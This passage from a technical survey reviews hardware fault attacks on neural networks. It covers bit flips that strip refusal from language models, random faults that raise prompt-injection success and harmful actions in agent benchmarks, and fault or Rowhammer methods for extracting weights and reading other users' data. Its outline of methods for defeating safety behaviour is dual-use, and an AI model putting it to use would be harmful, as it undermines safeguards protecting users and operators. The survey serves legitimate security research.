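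In a middle case, a company adapts a public model and keeps the new weights private. To test this, the researchers chose bit flips on one model and applied them at the same places in a related one. They emulated all of these faults.

| Flips chosen on | Applied to | What the two models share | Success before flips | Success after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B before its last training stage | Finished Tulu 3 8B | Everything except the last stage | 8.2% | 70.4% |
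| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Architecture and initial training | 1.3% | 49.1% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Architecture only | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Training methods, but not size | 13.8% | 16.4% |

The attack carried over well when both models came from the same initial training, probably because later training changes most weights only slightly. It hardly worked in the last two rows, where success rates of 16 to 20 per cent represent only two and four more harmful answers than the undamaged models gave.

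Four pairs of models are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. A private adaptation of a public model is at risk, but flips chosen on another model pose little risk to a model trained from scratch whose weights are kept secret.

### Smaller number formats

PrisonBreak's main tests used half precision, but operators increasingly deploy models in smaller formats. Coalson and colleagues ran one comparison of formats, on Vicuna 7B v1.3. The attack's success rate was 89 to 93 per cent in every floating-point format they tried, including BF16. With 8-bit integers, it was only 36.5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without flips.

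Zahran and colleagues studied the question in more detail, but only with emulated faults. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4-mini in half precision (FP16), an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8), and 8-bit and 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4). The table shows success rates after 25 and 150 flips, scored by the HarmBench classifier. Before any flips, the rates were between 4 and 18 per cent.

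| Format | Llama 3.2 3B (25 / 150 flips) | Llama 3 8B (25 / 150 flips) | Phi-4-mini (25 / 150 flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 87% / 85% | 79% / 93% | 92% / 87% |
| INT4 | 84% / 85% | 42% / 85% | 81% / 81% |
| INT8 | 52% / 86% | 26% / 74% | 32% / 80% |
| FP8 | 13% / 57% | 3% / 1% | 17% / 67% |

Both 8-bit formats gave substantial protection against 25 flips. INT8 lost most of that protection by 150 flips, while FP8 kept more of it, and the attack on the FP8 version of Llama 3 8B failed completely. Making 150 chosen flips is also harder on real hardware than making 25.

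The limited range of these formats is probably part of the explanation, since a flip can't push a weight much beyond the largest one that shares its scale. But the same limit applies to INT4, which was nearly as easy to attack as FP16 in two of the three models, so range can't be the full explanation, and using fewer bits does not in itself make a model safer.

Small differences in the table mean little because the results vary with the example requests used to guide the attack. When Zahran and colleagues repeated the half-precision attack with four sets of example requests, the best result within 25 flips varied by 8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 20 points for Phi-4-mini.

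They also tried changing one whole weight at a time instead of one bit. On the half-precision version of Llama 3.2 3B, changing five weights gave a success rate of 83 per cent but would have taken 42 bit flips. The attack restricted to single-bit changes reached 87 per cent with 25 flips.

Converting a model to a smaller number format after an attack doesn't necessarily repair it. The researchers converted two half-precision models with 150 flipped bits to FP8, INT8 and INT4. In FP8 and INT8, the attack's success rates stayed within 3 percentage points of the original 85 and 87 per cent. In INT4, they fell to 40 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 62 per cent for Phi-4-mini, presumably because the coarser rounding also disturbs the altered weights. The attacker would have to corrupt the model before the operator converts it, so this attack is more limited than one on a running service.

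### Breaking or steering a model

Later studies achieved large effects with even fewer flips, but most had effects other than removing refusal. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) emulated a single flip in models with up to 14 billion weights. Accuracy on a four-choice knowledge test fell from between 48 and 79 per cent to zero or nearly zero in almost every case. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the models were no longer giving usable answers. A model in that state doesn't refuse harmful requests, but it can't help with them either, and its operator would soon notice the failure.

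Physical faults can break a model too. In *JITterFlip* (2026), one Rowhammer flip in the code that controls inference made two models produce gibberish. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips chosen on a language model at least halved the accuracy of image-reading models built on it.

In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues used 3 to 14 bit flips to make three models give chosen wrong answers to two questions, one about the first president of the United States and the other about the world's highest mountain. One model named William Henry Harrison, the ninth president. The models kept much of their ability on other tasks. This attack is closer to PrisonBreak because the altered model still seems to work, but the researchers didn't test refusal. They needed the weights, and although they describe a Rowhammer setup, they give no separate results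 for physical faults.

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that does not require the victim model's weights. The attacker knows only the model's architecture and uses a public model of the same design to choose which bits to flip. With emulated faults, they broke models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, in one case with a single flip. When they also had access to the test questions, they made three models choose answer C for at least 90 per cent of the targeted questions.

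If refusal could be removed in the same way, keeping the weights secret would offer little protection. *Invisible Hands* shows that the same flips damage a model across many tasks, but not that they can remove refusal or that they work on a separately trained model of the same design. PrisonBreak's transfer test on the two Vicuna versions, which share only their architecture, suggests that flips aimed at refusal would not work on such a model.

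### Newer models, layered safeguards and server GPUs

None of these studies tried to remove refusal from a current frontier model. The largest model in the PrisonBreak experiments was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) provides some evidence that refusal remains fragile at a larger scale. In that study, a model with 320 billion parameters initially refused 92 to 100 per cent of the requests in six of seven harmful test sets. After its weights were edited, it refused between 8 and 48 per cent across all seven.

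That edit was made in software and was not limited to a few bit flips. The model also uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. A flip in one expert would not directly affect tokens routed to other experts, so an attacker might need more flips than in the older models.

PrisonBreak also targeted models that had no separate content filter. A filter with its own weights would be a second target for an attacker to defeat. The researchers tested several other countermeasures, but an attacker who planned for them could overcome most of their effect. Banerjee and colleagues considered faults that interfere with a guard model's input, but did not combine them with flips that remove refusal.

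The physical test also ran on different hardware from what large services use. The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, whereas data-centre GPUs such as the A100 use high-bandwidth memory, which is built differently. Zahran and colleagues ran their experiments on A100s but only emulated the flips. None of these studies removed refusal through a physical fault in a server GPU.

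## Random faults and the safety behaviour of models and agents

Deliberately chosen bit flips can make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. Faults from cosmic rays or defective chips are untargeted, so they could do the same only if they happened to disturb weights that matter to refusal and still left the model able to write a usable answer.

### The odds of an accidental hit

A model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format has 8 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. Zahran and colleagues removed most refusals from a model of this size by flipping 25 chosen bits. The probability that one random flip hits any of those 25 bits is 25 ÷ (1.28 × 10¹¹), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one in 5 billion), and a hit would supply only one of the 25 flips.

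The true figure could be higher, because the 25 bits are only one set found by one search. Coalson and colleagues still found changes that removed most refusals when they were limited to ten flippable memory cells, so many other sets probably work too. An accidental fault can also corrupt several bits at once, or change a scaling factor that a whole layer shares.

If a million different bits could each noticeably weaken refusal, a random flip would hit one of them about once in 128,000 times. Nobody knows the real number, and testing every bit would take far too long, so researchers test random samples. If n random faults are all harmless, the true share of harmful ones is below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand harmless faults therefore rule out a share above 0.3 per cent, but not a share of one in a million.

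### Agents running on a corrupted weight

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email program or a payment system, and reading what they return. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) recorded 6,814 agent runs on 218 tasks. More than 2,400 runs had no fault. In each of the other runs, over 4,300, the researchers used software to flip two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The corrupted weight stayed in place for the whole run, while the tools and the program around the model worked normally.

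The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model issues commands to smart-home devices. In AgentDojo, the agent does office-style tasks in which some of the text it reads contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker. In Agentic Misalignment, the agent faces invented situations where it could decide to do something harmful. Rubey and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on all three and used two other open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, for comparison.

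The runs used double bit flips because ECC repairs single ones. ECC normally detects double flips too, so a double flip would reach the model unnoticed only if ECC were off or the error arose outside the protected memory. The runs are evidence of what such a fault does once it reaches the model, but they don't measure how often that would happen.

| Model | Prompt injections that succeeded, clean → faulted | Runs with a harmful action, clean → faulted |
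|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

On average, random faults changed the success rate of prompt injections by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, lowering it in two models and raising it in one. For these figures, the researchers compared only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault. This avoids counting a broken agent as one that resisted the attacker, but it also excludes any run in which the fault both spoiled the task and let the injection succeed.

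The results for harmful actions are harder to interpret. Harmful actions rose by 8.9 points in Qwen3.6-27B and fell slightly in the other two models. A separate classifier of harmful behaviour showed the same pattern. Rubey and colleagues write that more rigorous statistics are needed to distinguish the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

Their numbers support that caution. The clean rates in this test are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests few clean runs. If there were only 18 per model, chance alone would typically move a rate of one third by about 11 points. On AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-27B completed 57 per cent of users' tasks with faults and 51 per cent without. Random faults are unlikely to make a model better at these tasks, so the six-point difference is probably noise.

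### One bad fault behind a steady average

Rubey and colleagues then picked one fault that had let a prompt injection succeed and ran the same corrupted copy of Qwen3.6-27B on every AgentDojo task. The injection success rate rose from 31 per cent without the fault to 43 per cent with it, and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack. The agent completed 58 per cent of the users' tasks with the fault and 56 per cent without it, so an operator who watched only task performance would not have noticed the fault.

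This result is compatible with the steady averages. If one random fault in 100 raised the success rate by 12 points and the other 99 did nothing, the average would rise by 0.12 points, which is less than any change in the table. The average is the expected effect of a random fault. The selected fault is an example of how bad a rare fault can be, but it can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur.

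Selection also tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, and the Slack tasks stand out because the effect was especially large there. Replaying the fault on the whole benchmark partly guards against this, since most of those tasks played no part in the choice, but the results still come from one fault in one model.

The main experiment can't show how many faults resemble the selected one. Each faulted run used a new fault, so each fault was generally tested on only one task. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of faults and replay each one on the full set of tasks.

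For general language ability, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) comes closer to that design. The researchers flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in 500 separate trials. The model collapsed in 26 of them (5.2 per cent) and stayed close to normal in most of the rest. Each trial flipped about three bits in every 10,000, far more than ordinary hardware errors would. But when the researchers replayed the flips from some of the collapsed trials one at a time, they found single bits that could cause a collapse alone.

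A small random sample of bits can easily miss the dangerous ones. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of flipping bits selected for their impact with those of flipping 15 random bits. Flipping the selected bits broke the models or made them produce harmful text, while flipping the random bits caused only isolated fluctuations. If one bit in ten were dangerous, a random sample of 15 would miss all the dangerous bits about a fifth of the time.

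### Gibberish and fluent errors

The largest body of evidence on random faults concerns ordinary tasks such as answering questions and translating. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) emulated more than 13 million soft errors, as engineers call temporary faults of this kind. Performance fell by an average of 2.28 per cent of its normal level, and by 13.09 per cent in the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models on 13 tasks and found that accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on tasks requiring written answers.

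These scores don't distinguish obviously broken answers from wrong answers that read well. Sun and colleagues therefore sorted the wrong answers to the maths problems into distorted ones, which repeated themselves or contained meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally. In one example, a plus sign turned into a minus in the second step of a calculation, and the model carried the mistake through to a confident final answer. Most wrong answers were of the subtle type, except when memory faults hit Qwen2.5-7B.

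The position of the flipped bit largely determines whether the output is gibberish or subtly wrong. Flips that affected only the fraction bits of a number never produced gibberish, though some led to subtly wrong answers. These flips change a value by less than a factor of two, which can change a close choice between two words but can't overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Flips in the top exponent bit caused the largest share of both types of error. When two random bits of a 16-bit weight flip, the chance that one of them is the top exponent bit is one in eight.

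Huang and colleagues also found that flips in the top exponent bit did the most damage. On yes-or-no questions, such a flip cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 84 to 63 per cent, while flips elsewhere left accuracy at 80 per cent or more.

In the maths test, faults in stored weights distorted 13.28 per cent of answers, while faults in single calculations distorted only about 1 per cent. The model's normalization steps, which rescale values between layers, can shrink a single wrong result before it spreads, but a wrong weight causes new errors at every token.

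Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, varied the number of flips instead. They raised the error rate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ flips per bit and sorted the faulty answers into four types:

- Token corruption: nonsense or malformed words.
- Language drift: grammatical text that mixes languages, for example English and Chinese.
- Logical corruption: fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or circular reasoning.
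- Premature termination: an answer that stops before the reasoning is complete.

On competition maths problems, logical corruption was the main type of faulty output at the lowest error rates. Language drift and premature termination appeared as the rate rose, and at the highest rates nearly all faulty outputs were token corruption. The change was more abrupt when models wrote code. Logical corruption was the main type up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that all faulty outputs were nonsense.

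For the 8-billion-weight model in the odds calculation, a rate of 10⁻⁹ means about 128 flips at once. Wen and colleagues give a typical rate of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for ECC-protected memory in data centres, which would mean roughly one flip or none. By this measure, if a fault on ordinary hardware changes an answer, it is more likely to produce a fluent mistake than gibberish.

In an agent, the two types have different consequences. The gibberish in Rubey and colleagues' runs was usually a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token until it reached its length limit. Storms occurred in 1.3 to 11.3 per cent of the faulted AgentDojo runs, depending on the model. The agents never recovered from one, but they took no action, because the output contained no valid command. The main effect was to use more computing time. Across the benchmarks, faults made Qwen3.6-27B generate 38 per cent more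 text, and runs with token storms accounted for 96 per cent of the increase.

Agents recovered from some smaller errors, completing the task after 3 to 26 per cent of malformed tool calls, either because they noticed that nothing had changed or because they compared the call with the tool's specification. An agent gets no such warning when an error is fluent. Rubey and colleagues describe examples in which the agent misread a number, changed a transaction without justification or escalated a problem to the wrong place. Each command was valid, so the tools would carry it out.

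### Refusal after a random fault

None of the text experiments by Sun, Huang or Wen and their colleagues tested refusal. The closest test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Sun and colleagues found an average change of only 0.04 per cent on it, but a model can be truthful and still agree to a harmful request. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), a study of bit flips in cached text, makes the related criticism that earlier experiments counted errors or changed answers without measuring what share of the changes did harm.

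Hardware faults could harm refusal more than average accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that computation faults did the most damage to multiple-choice answers when they occurred as the model chose its first token, and refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in several ways, mostly far more severely than a bit flip would. The first abilities to fail were those where the intact model only narrowly preferred the right answer. If a model only narrowly refuses some borderline requests, those refusals may also fail first. That is a guess, since the study's conclusions concern short answers to questions such as the capital of a country.

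Only one study appears to have directly measured refusal under random faults. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) mainly investigated deliberate electromagnetic attacks on small computers of the kind that control robots, but it also emulated random faults in software. Each fault replaced 16 neighbouring bytes of a model's weights with random values. The devices studied encrypt memory in blocks of that size, so even a single flipped bit scrambles a whole block. The fault was present only while the model processed the request, and the answer was generated with clean weights.

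The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from a standard test set to Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and two other language models labelled the answers. The table shows how many of the random faults led to at least ten more unsafe answers than the undamaged model gave. NVFP4 and MXFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats, and GGUF is a file format popular for running models on personal computers.

| Number format | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Faults sampled per model |
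|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3% | 13–14% | 100 |
| FP8, INT8, INT4, NVFP4 | 0% | 0% | 200 in each format |
| MXFP4 | 0% | 2% | 200 |
| Three GGUF formats | 2–4% | 4–7% | 100 in each format |

Random faults can therefore weaken refusal, at least in small models. These percentages can't be compared directly with the much lower figure of one in 5 billion from the odds calculation, because each fault here scrambled 128 bits and the test counted any fault that weakened refusal, not just those that hit a known set of bits. The samples are also small. Three harmful faults in 100 are consistent with a true share of about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, and none in 200 with a share of up to 1.5 per cent.

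The differences between formats follow from how large a wrong value can become. A random block of BF16 weights almost always contains a number above 10²⁴. In the smaller formats, only a fault in a scale can produce an enormous value. FP8 and INT8 have so few scales that a random fault almost never hits one, but many GGUF files store a scale with every 32 weights, so a random fault often hits one.

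These faults are dangerous because an enormous value doesn't always produce gibberish. In Llama, the later layers lost information about the request, and the model then continued with intact weights. Gemma has an extra normalization step that can turn an overflowing result into zero, so the model continues without one component's contribution. In BF16, 17 per cent of the faults in Llama and 5 per cent of those in Gemma produced almost nothing but garbled text.

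A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily give unsafe answers. Horvath and colleagues counted refusal phrases such as "I cannot". After 11.6 per cent of the BF16 faults in Llama, at least 20 fewer answers contained such a phrase and the text was mostly not garbled. That is nearly four times the share of faults that led to ten more unsafe answers. Many of the answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe were vague, evasive or off the subject.

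Here too, the worst fault caused many more unsafe answers than the average fault. The researchers tried 20 random faults in one part of Llama and gave the model all 100 requests after each. The model gave 8 or 9 unsafe answers without a fault, depending on the judge. With a fault, it gave 14 on average, with a median of 10 or 11, and the worst fault led to 41 or 42.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a larger model. Sun and colleagues found no clear link between size and resilience in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions rather than refusal.

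## Recovering a model's parameters from how faults behave

A fault that changes a model's output reveals something about the numbers used to compute it. A fault with no visible effect can also be informative, because the attacker may know that a different stored value would have changed the output. A side channel is a way for information to leak through a system's behaviour instead of its intended output.

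Cryptographers have used faults this way since the 1990s. Hommes and colleagues recount that the first such attack targeted RSA, a widely used system for digital signatures. The attacker needed only one correct and one faulty signature to forge new ones.

The secret in a neural network is its parameters, which are the weights and the biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). Someone who recovers them can run the model without paying for it or study it for weaknesses. Coalson and colleagues, for example, needed a model's weights to find the bit flips that stopped it from refusing harmful requests.

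### Reversing the sign of one product

*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020), short for "sign bit flip fault", was the first paper to use faults to extract a network's parameters.

Suppose that one of the products in a neuron's sum is wx, where x is the input and w is the weight, and that a fault flips its sign to −wx. The neuron's sum then falls by 2wx, while all the other products stay the same. An attacker who knows x and sees the sum with and without the fault can calculate the weight:

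w = (sum without fault − sum with fault) ÷ 2x

If the input x is 2 and the weight w is 0.3, the product changes from 0.6 to −0.6 and the sum falls by 1.2. Dividing 1.2 by 2x, which is 4, gives the weight, 0.3. The attacker doesn't need to know the neuron's other weights.

Classifiers rarely show these sums to their users, but many report a probability for each class. Softmax turns the sum y for one class into a probability z:

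z = e^y ÷ (e^y + B)

Here B is the total of the same exponentials for all the other classes. The attacker doesn't know B, but can rewrite the formula as 1/z − 1 = B ÷ e^y. The fault changes y and leaves B alone, so B cancels when the attacker divides the value with the fault by the value without it. If z′ is the probability with the fault, then:

(1/z′ − 1) ÷ (1/z − 1) = e^(2wx)

w = ln[(1/z′ − 1) ÷ (1/z − 1)] ÷ 2x

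Suppose the class in the example had a probability of 0.5 before the fault. The fault lowers it to about 0.23, so 1/z − 1 rises from 1 to 3.32. The natural logarithm of 3.32 is 1.2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.3 again. The same calculation without the x gives the neuron's bias.

The result is exact apart from rounding error because every unknown quantity cancels out. With 64-bit numbers, the recovered weights were off by at most 10⁻¹³. The best earlier attack that used only a model's outputs had an error of 9 × 10⁻⁷ on a two-layer network.

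Breier and colleagues tested the method on eleven public image-recognition networks. They replaced the last layer of each with a new one that sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, and then recovered that layer's parameters. Recovering each weight takes one fault and at most two runs of the model. In ResNet-50, 2,048 inputs feed the ten classes, so the attack needs 20,480 faults to recover all the layer's weights. VGG-16 has a wider last layer and needs 250,880. The researchers emulated all the faults in software.

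### Why the method stops at the last layer

The networks in these tests are modeled on a common form of transfer learning, in which a developer takes a public network, keeps every layer except the last unchanged, and trains a new last layer for a private task. Because the other layers are public, an attacker can run them on a picture to get x, the input to the last layer.

If the developer had also retrained earlier layers, the attacker would not know x. A fault in one of those layers would also be harder to analyse, because its effect would pass through other layers with unknown weights before it reached the output. The attack therefore recovers only the new layer. That layer is the only secret part of a network whose earlier layers were not retrained, but in ResNet-50 it contains less than 0.1 per cent of about 23.5 million weights.

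The formula also needs precise probabilities. For a weight of 0.02 and an input of 1, reversing the sign of the product only lowers a probability from 0.50 to 0.49. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, a rounding error of 0.005 shifts the estimated weight by about 0.01, half its true value. The formula cannot be used if the service reports only the winning class.

In the same tests, a copy was as accurate as the original model once its parameters were correct to two decimal places, which is far less precise than the original result. Greater precision would mainly help an attacker who wants to find inputs that the original model only just classifies correctly.

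There is now some physical evidence for attacks on the output layer. Hommes and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by Mun and colleagues that used electromagnetic faults to extract weights and biases from a network on an 8-bit microcontroller.

### Forcing a bit to 1

An attacker can also learn a stored bit by trying to overwrite it. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) adapted a method that cryptographers had long used on secret keys. The attacker forces one bit of a weight to 1 while the model runs. If the bit was already 1, nothing changes. If it was 0, the weight is now wrong and the output may change. A changed output proves that the bit was 0.

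An unchanged output is harder to interpret. In an encryption program, it would show that the bit was already 1, because even one wrong bit in the key normally changes the result. But many small errors don't change a neural network's output, so the bit could have been 0 before the fault.

Hector and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by choosing inputs that the model didn't clearly assign to one class. Their models gave each class a whole-number score from 0 to 127. When one class had the full 127, most small changes to the weights disappeared in the rounding. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a test image whose score was split between classes revealed 8,438 bits on average, compared with 131 for an image that the model classified with full confidence. Artificial images that split the score also work, so the attacker doesn't need real ones.

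An attacker can also infer some bits of a weight from others, since forcing a high bit from 0 to 1 changes the weight more than forcing a low one. If forcing a low bit changes the output, forcing a higher bit should too, unless that bit was already 1. In the researchers' example, the chip stores the weight 125 as 01111101. The direct test reveals the two 0s, and the attacker can then infer the five 1s between them, so only the last bit remains unknown. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this reasoning raised the share of recovered bits from 47 to 80 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of the inferred bits were wrong.

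In the main experiments, the researchers emulated these faults in two networks with 8-bit weights: a digit network with about 109,000 weights and a CIFAR-10 network with about 89,000. With 1,500 inputs, they recovered about 90 per cent of the top bits in the CIFAR-10 network. The top bit of an 8-bit integer shows whether the weight is negative, so they learned the sign of most weights but not their exact size.

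### From stolen bits to a working copy

The recovered bits alone are not enough to make a working copy of a model. When Hector and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random, their copy of the CIFAR-10 network classified only 26 per cent of the images correctly. They then trained the copy on 8 per cent of the original training data, keeping each weight within the range its known bits allowed. For instance, a weight whose first two bits are 0 must lie between 0 and 63.

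After this training, the copy reached 75.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.4 per cent for the original, and gave the same answer as the original on 85.6 per cent of the test images. The copy of the digit network agreed with its original on 96.4 per cent. However, the main comparison doesn't include a copy trained on the same images without any stolen bits, so it doesn't show how much the stolen bits contributed to the accuracy.

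They also ran a small physical test with a laser on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller. Using 15 inputs, they recovered 90 per cent of the top bits in about three hours. Each run took 150 milliseconds, so the test involved about 72,000 faults, which implies a network of only about 600 weights. The test confirms that a laser can produce the required fault very reliably. However, they already knew the weights and had added a signal to show when to fire the laser, so an outsider would have had a much harder task.

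The time needed rises quickly for larger networks, because each combination of one bit and one input needs its own run. For the CIFAR-10 network, testing every bit with 1,500 inputs would take up to 1.07 billion runs, or about five years at the same speed. Using 150 inputs would take about six months and still reveal about 80 per cent of the top bits. An attacker could save more time by no longer testing a bit once it proved to be 0.

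### Reading a neighbour's memory

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used physical faults to obtain the same kind of partial information from a larger model. The attack used Rowhammer to flip bits in the attacker's own memory, leaving the victim's data unchanged. The pattern of flips revealed what the victim had stored in neighbouring memory.

The attack works because a vulnerable memory cell flips much more readily when the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value. Suppose the attacker's cell holds a 0, and its two neighbors are a 1 that the attacker put there and one bit of the victim's weights. If the attacker's cell flips, the victim's bit is very likely a 1; otherwise, it is very likely a 0. An earlier attack called RAMBleed used the same effect to recover an encryption key.

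The victim's model keeps working normally during the attack, so no crash or loss of accuracy alerts the operator. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and has to know the model's architecture, but doesn't need to query the model.

Rakin and colleagues ran the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and DDR3, an older type of memory. They targeted ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million 8-bit weights. They recovered about 90 per cent of the top bits after 4,000 rounds of hammering over 10.4 days. When they tried to recover all the bits, the attack took 17.3 days and yielded the complete value of 55 to 63 per cent of the weights.

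They then trained a copy on about 8 per cent of the training data, using the method that Hector and colleagues later adopted. They also trained a copy with the same architecture and training images but no stolen bits, which the later study did not do. The table shows how accurately each copy classified CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | Copy without stolen bits | Copy with top bits | Copy with all recovered bits | Original |
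|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| VGG-11 | 70.9% | 79.8% | 84.7% | 90.0% |

For ResNet-18, the top bits alone added 16 percentage points, and the copy agreed with the original on 90.6 per cent of the test images. The remaining bits hardly helped the copies of the two ResNet models but improved the copy of VGG-11 by about 5 points. A shorter, 3.9-day attack produced a ResNet-18 copy with only 77 per cent accuracy.

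The ResNet-18 row is the most reliable because the researchers appear to have measured the share of recovered bits only on that model and assumed the same share for the others. They give the same number of days for all three models, although by their own count VGG-11 has twelve times as many weights as ResNet-18.

The benefit of the stolen bits also depended on the task. They raised the copy's accuracy from 33 to 60 per cent on a harder set of images with 100 classes. On German traffic signs, a copy made without stolen bits reached 98.7 per cent, so the bits could add at most 1.3 percentage points. On another network, a training method called MixMatch, which doesn't involve a hardware attack, produced a copy with 93.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.4 per cent for DeepSteal. Someone who only wants an accurate copy may therefore get a better one by improving the training method than by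 running Rowhammer for ten days.

A stronger reason to steal the bits is that even a partial copy of a model can help an attacker prepare a further attack. Rakin and colleagues used their copies to design adversarial images, which have small changes meant to make a classifier fail. Images designed on the copy made without stolen bits lowered the real ResNet-18's accuracy to 62.6 per cent, while those designed on the copy with the stolen top bits lowered it to 2.2 per cent, almost as low as when the images were designed with full knowledge of the weights.

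### Obstacles to stealing a language model

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended any of these methods to a language model or any other transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use.

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The last layer of Llama 3 8B has roughly 525 million weights, connecting 4,096 inputs to a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The sign-flip method would need a separate, precisely aimed fault for each weight. An 8-bit version of the whole model contains about 64 billion bits, and forcing each bit once at 100 runs a second would take about 20 years. DeepSteal took 10.4 days for 11 million weights, so it would also take about 20 years for 8 billion if the time grew in proportion. This estimate is crude because the speed also depends on the memory and on how many of its cells can flip.

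The sign-flip method is also limited to recovering the last layer. Developers who adapt a public language model usually change weights in many layers, so the inputs to the last layer would not be public.

Language-model services also give the attacker less to measure. Many return text instead of a full set of probabilities, and they often choose tokens partly at random. A safe-error attack treats any difference between two outputs as the effect of the fault, so it needs a model that always gives the same output for the same input. When Hector and colleagues added small random variations to one layer of their CIFAR-10 network, the attack stopped working. An attacker would have needed at least 1,000 runs per input to average out the variations.

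Filling in a language model's missing bits would be another large task. DeepSteal's copies needed only 4,096 training images for CIFAR-10, about 8 per cent of the training set. Language models learn from trillions of tokens, and 8 per cent of that would be a huge amount of text to obtain and process. A language model might need much less if the signs of most of its weights were known, but nobody appears to have tried this.

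The laser attack relies on how a microcontroller reads its flash memory, and DeepSteal ran on memory attached to an ordinary processor. Large language models usually keep their weights in GPU memory instead, where none of these extraction methods has yet worked.

The attacker's need to know the model's architecture offers less protection. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered the architecture using a program on the same machine, physical access or a compiled copy of the model. For language models, even the normal query interface can reveal it. Many companies also build on public models whose architecture is already known.

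Attacks that use only queries also have scaling problems. One recovered about 100,000 parameters of a two-layer network almost perfectly, but needed around 3 million queries. According to *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024), later work succeeded on a network with four hidden layers when the model returned only the predicted class. Those attacks worked only on networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Safe-error attacks and DeepSteal don't have that limit, and both worked on convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

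### Whether an attacker needs the weights

In a study separate from *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted parameters from a GPU's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. They measured electromagnetic emissions close to the chip and did not cause any faults. This passive side channel requires physical access to the machine.

Attackers can break some models without knowing any of their parameters. Abumandour and colleagues did this with physical Rowhammer bit flips in five image classifiers, a network that recognises spoken commands, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They targeted a small set of values that compressed models still store at high precision, such as those that rescale results between layers. Every model's median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

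That attack only makes a model useless. Removing refusal while keeping the model's other abilities requires choosing bits more carefully, and Coalson and colleagues chose them using the weights of either the target or a closely related model. If the target is private and has no closely related public model, a partial copy like DeepSteal's might be a substitute, but no published study appears to have tested this on refusal. An attacker who could use a fault to get past the GPU's memory protection could read the weights directly and would not need a partial copy.

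## Faults that expose other users' text and stored models

Stealing a model one weight at a time is slow because the attacker has to infer each value from the effects of a fault. A fault can expose data much faster if it changes the record of which user may access which part of memory, because the system then fetches another user's data and treats it as correct.

Researchers published attacks on two such records in 2026. BlockJack corrupts the block table of a language-model service, which lets one customer's request read another customer's cached text. GPUBreach corrupts a GPU's page tables, letting a program read everything in the GPU's memory.

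### One wrong entry in a block table

The block table lists the cached blocks that belong to each request. In the earlier example, one wrong entry in Anna's row made the model use part of Ben's text. A wrong entry in Ben's row can cause harm too:

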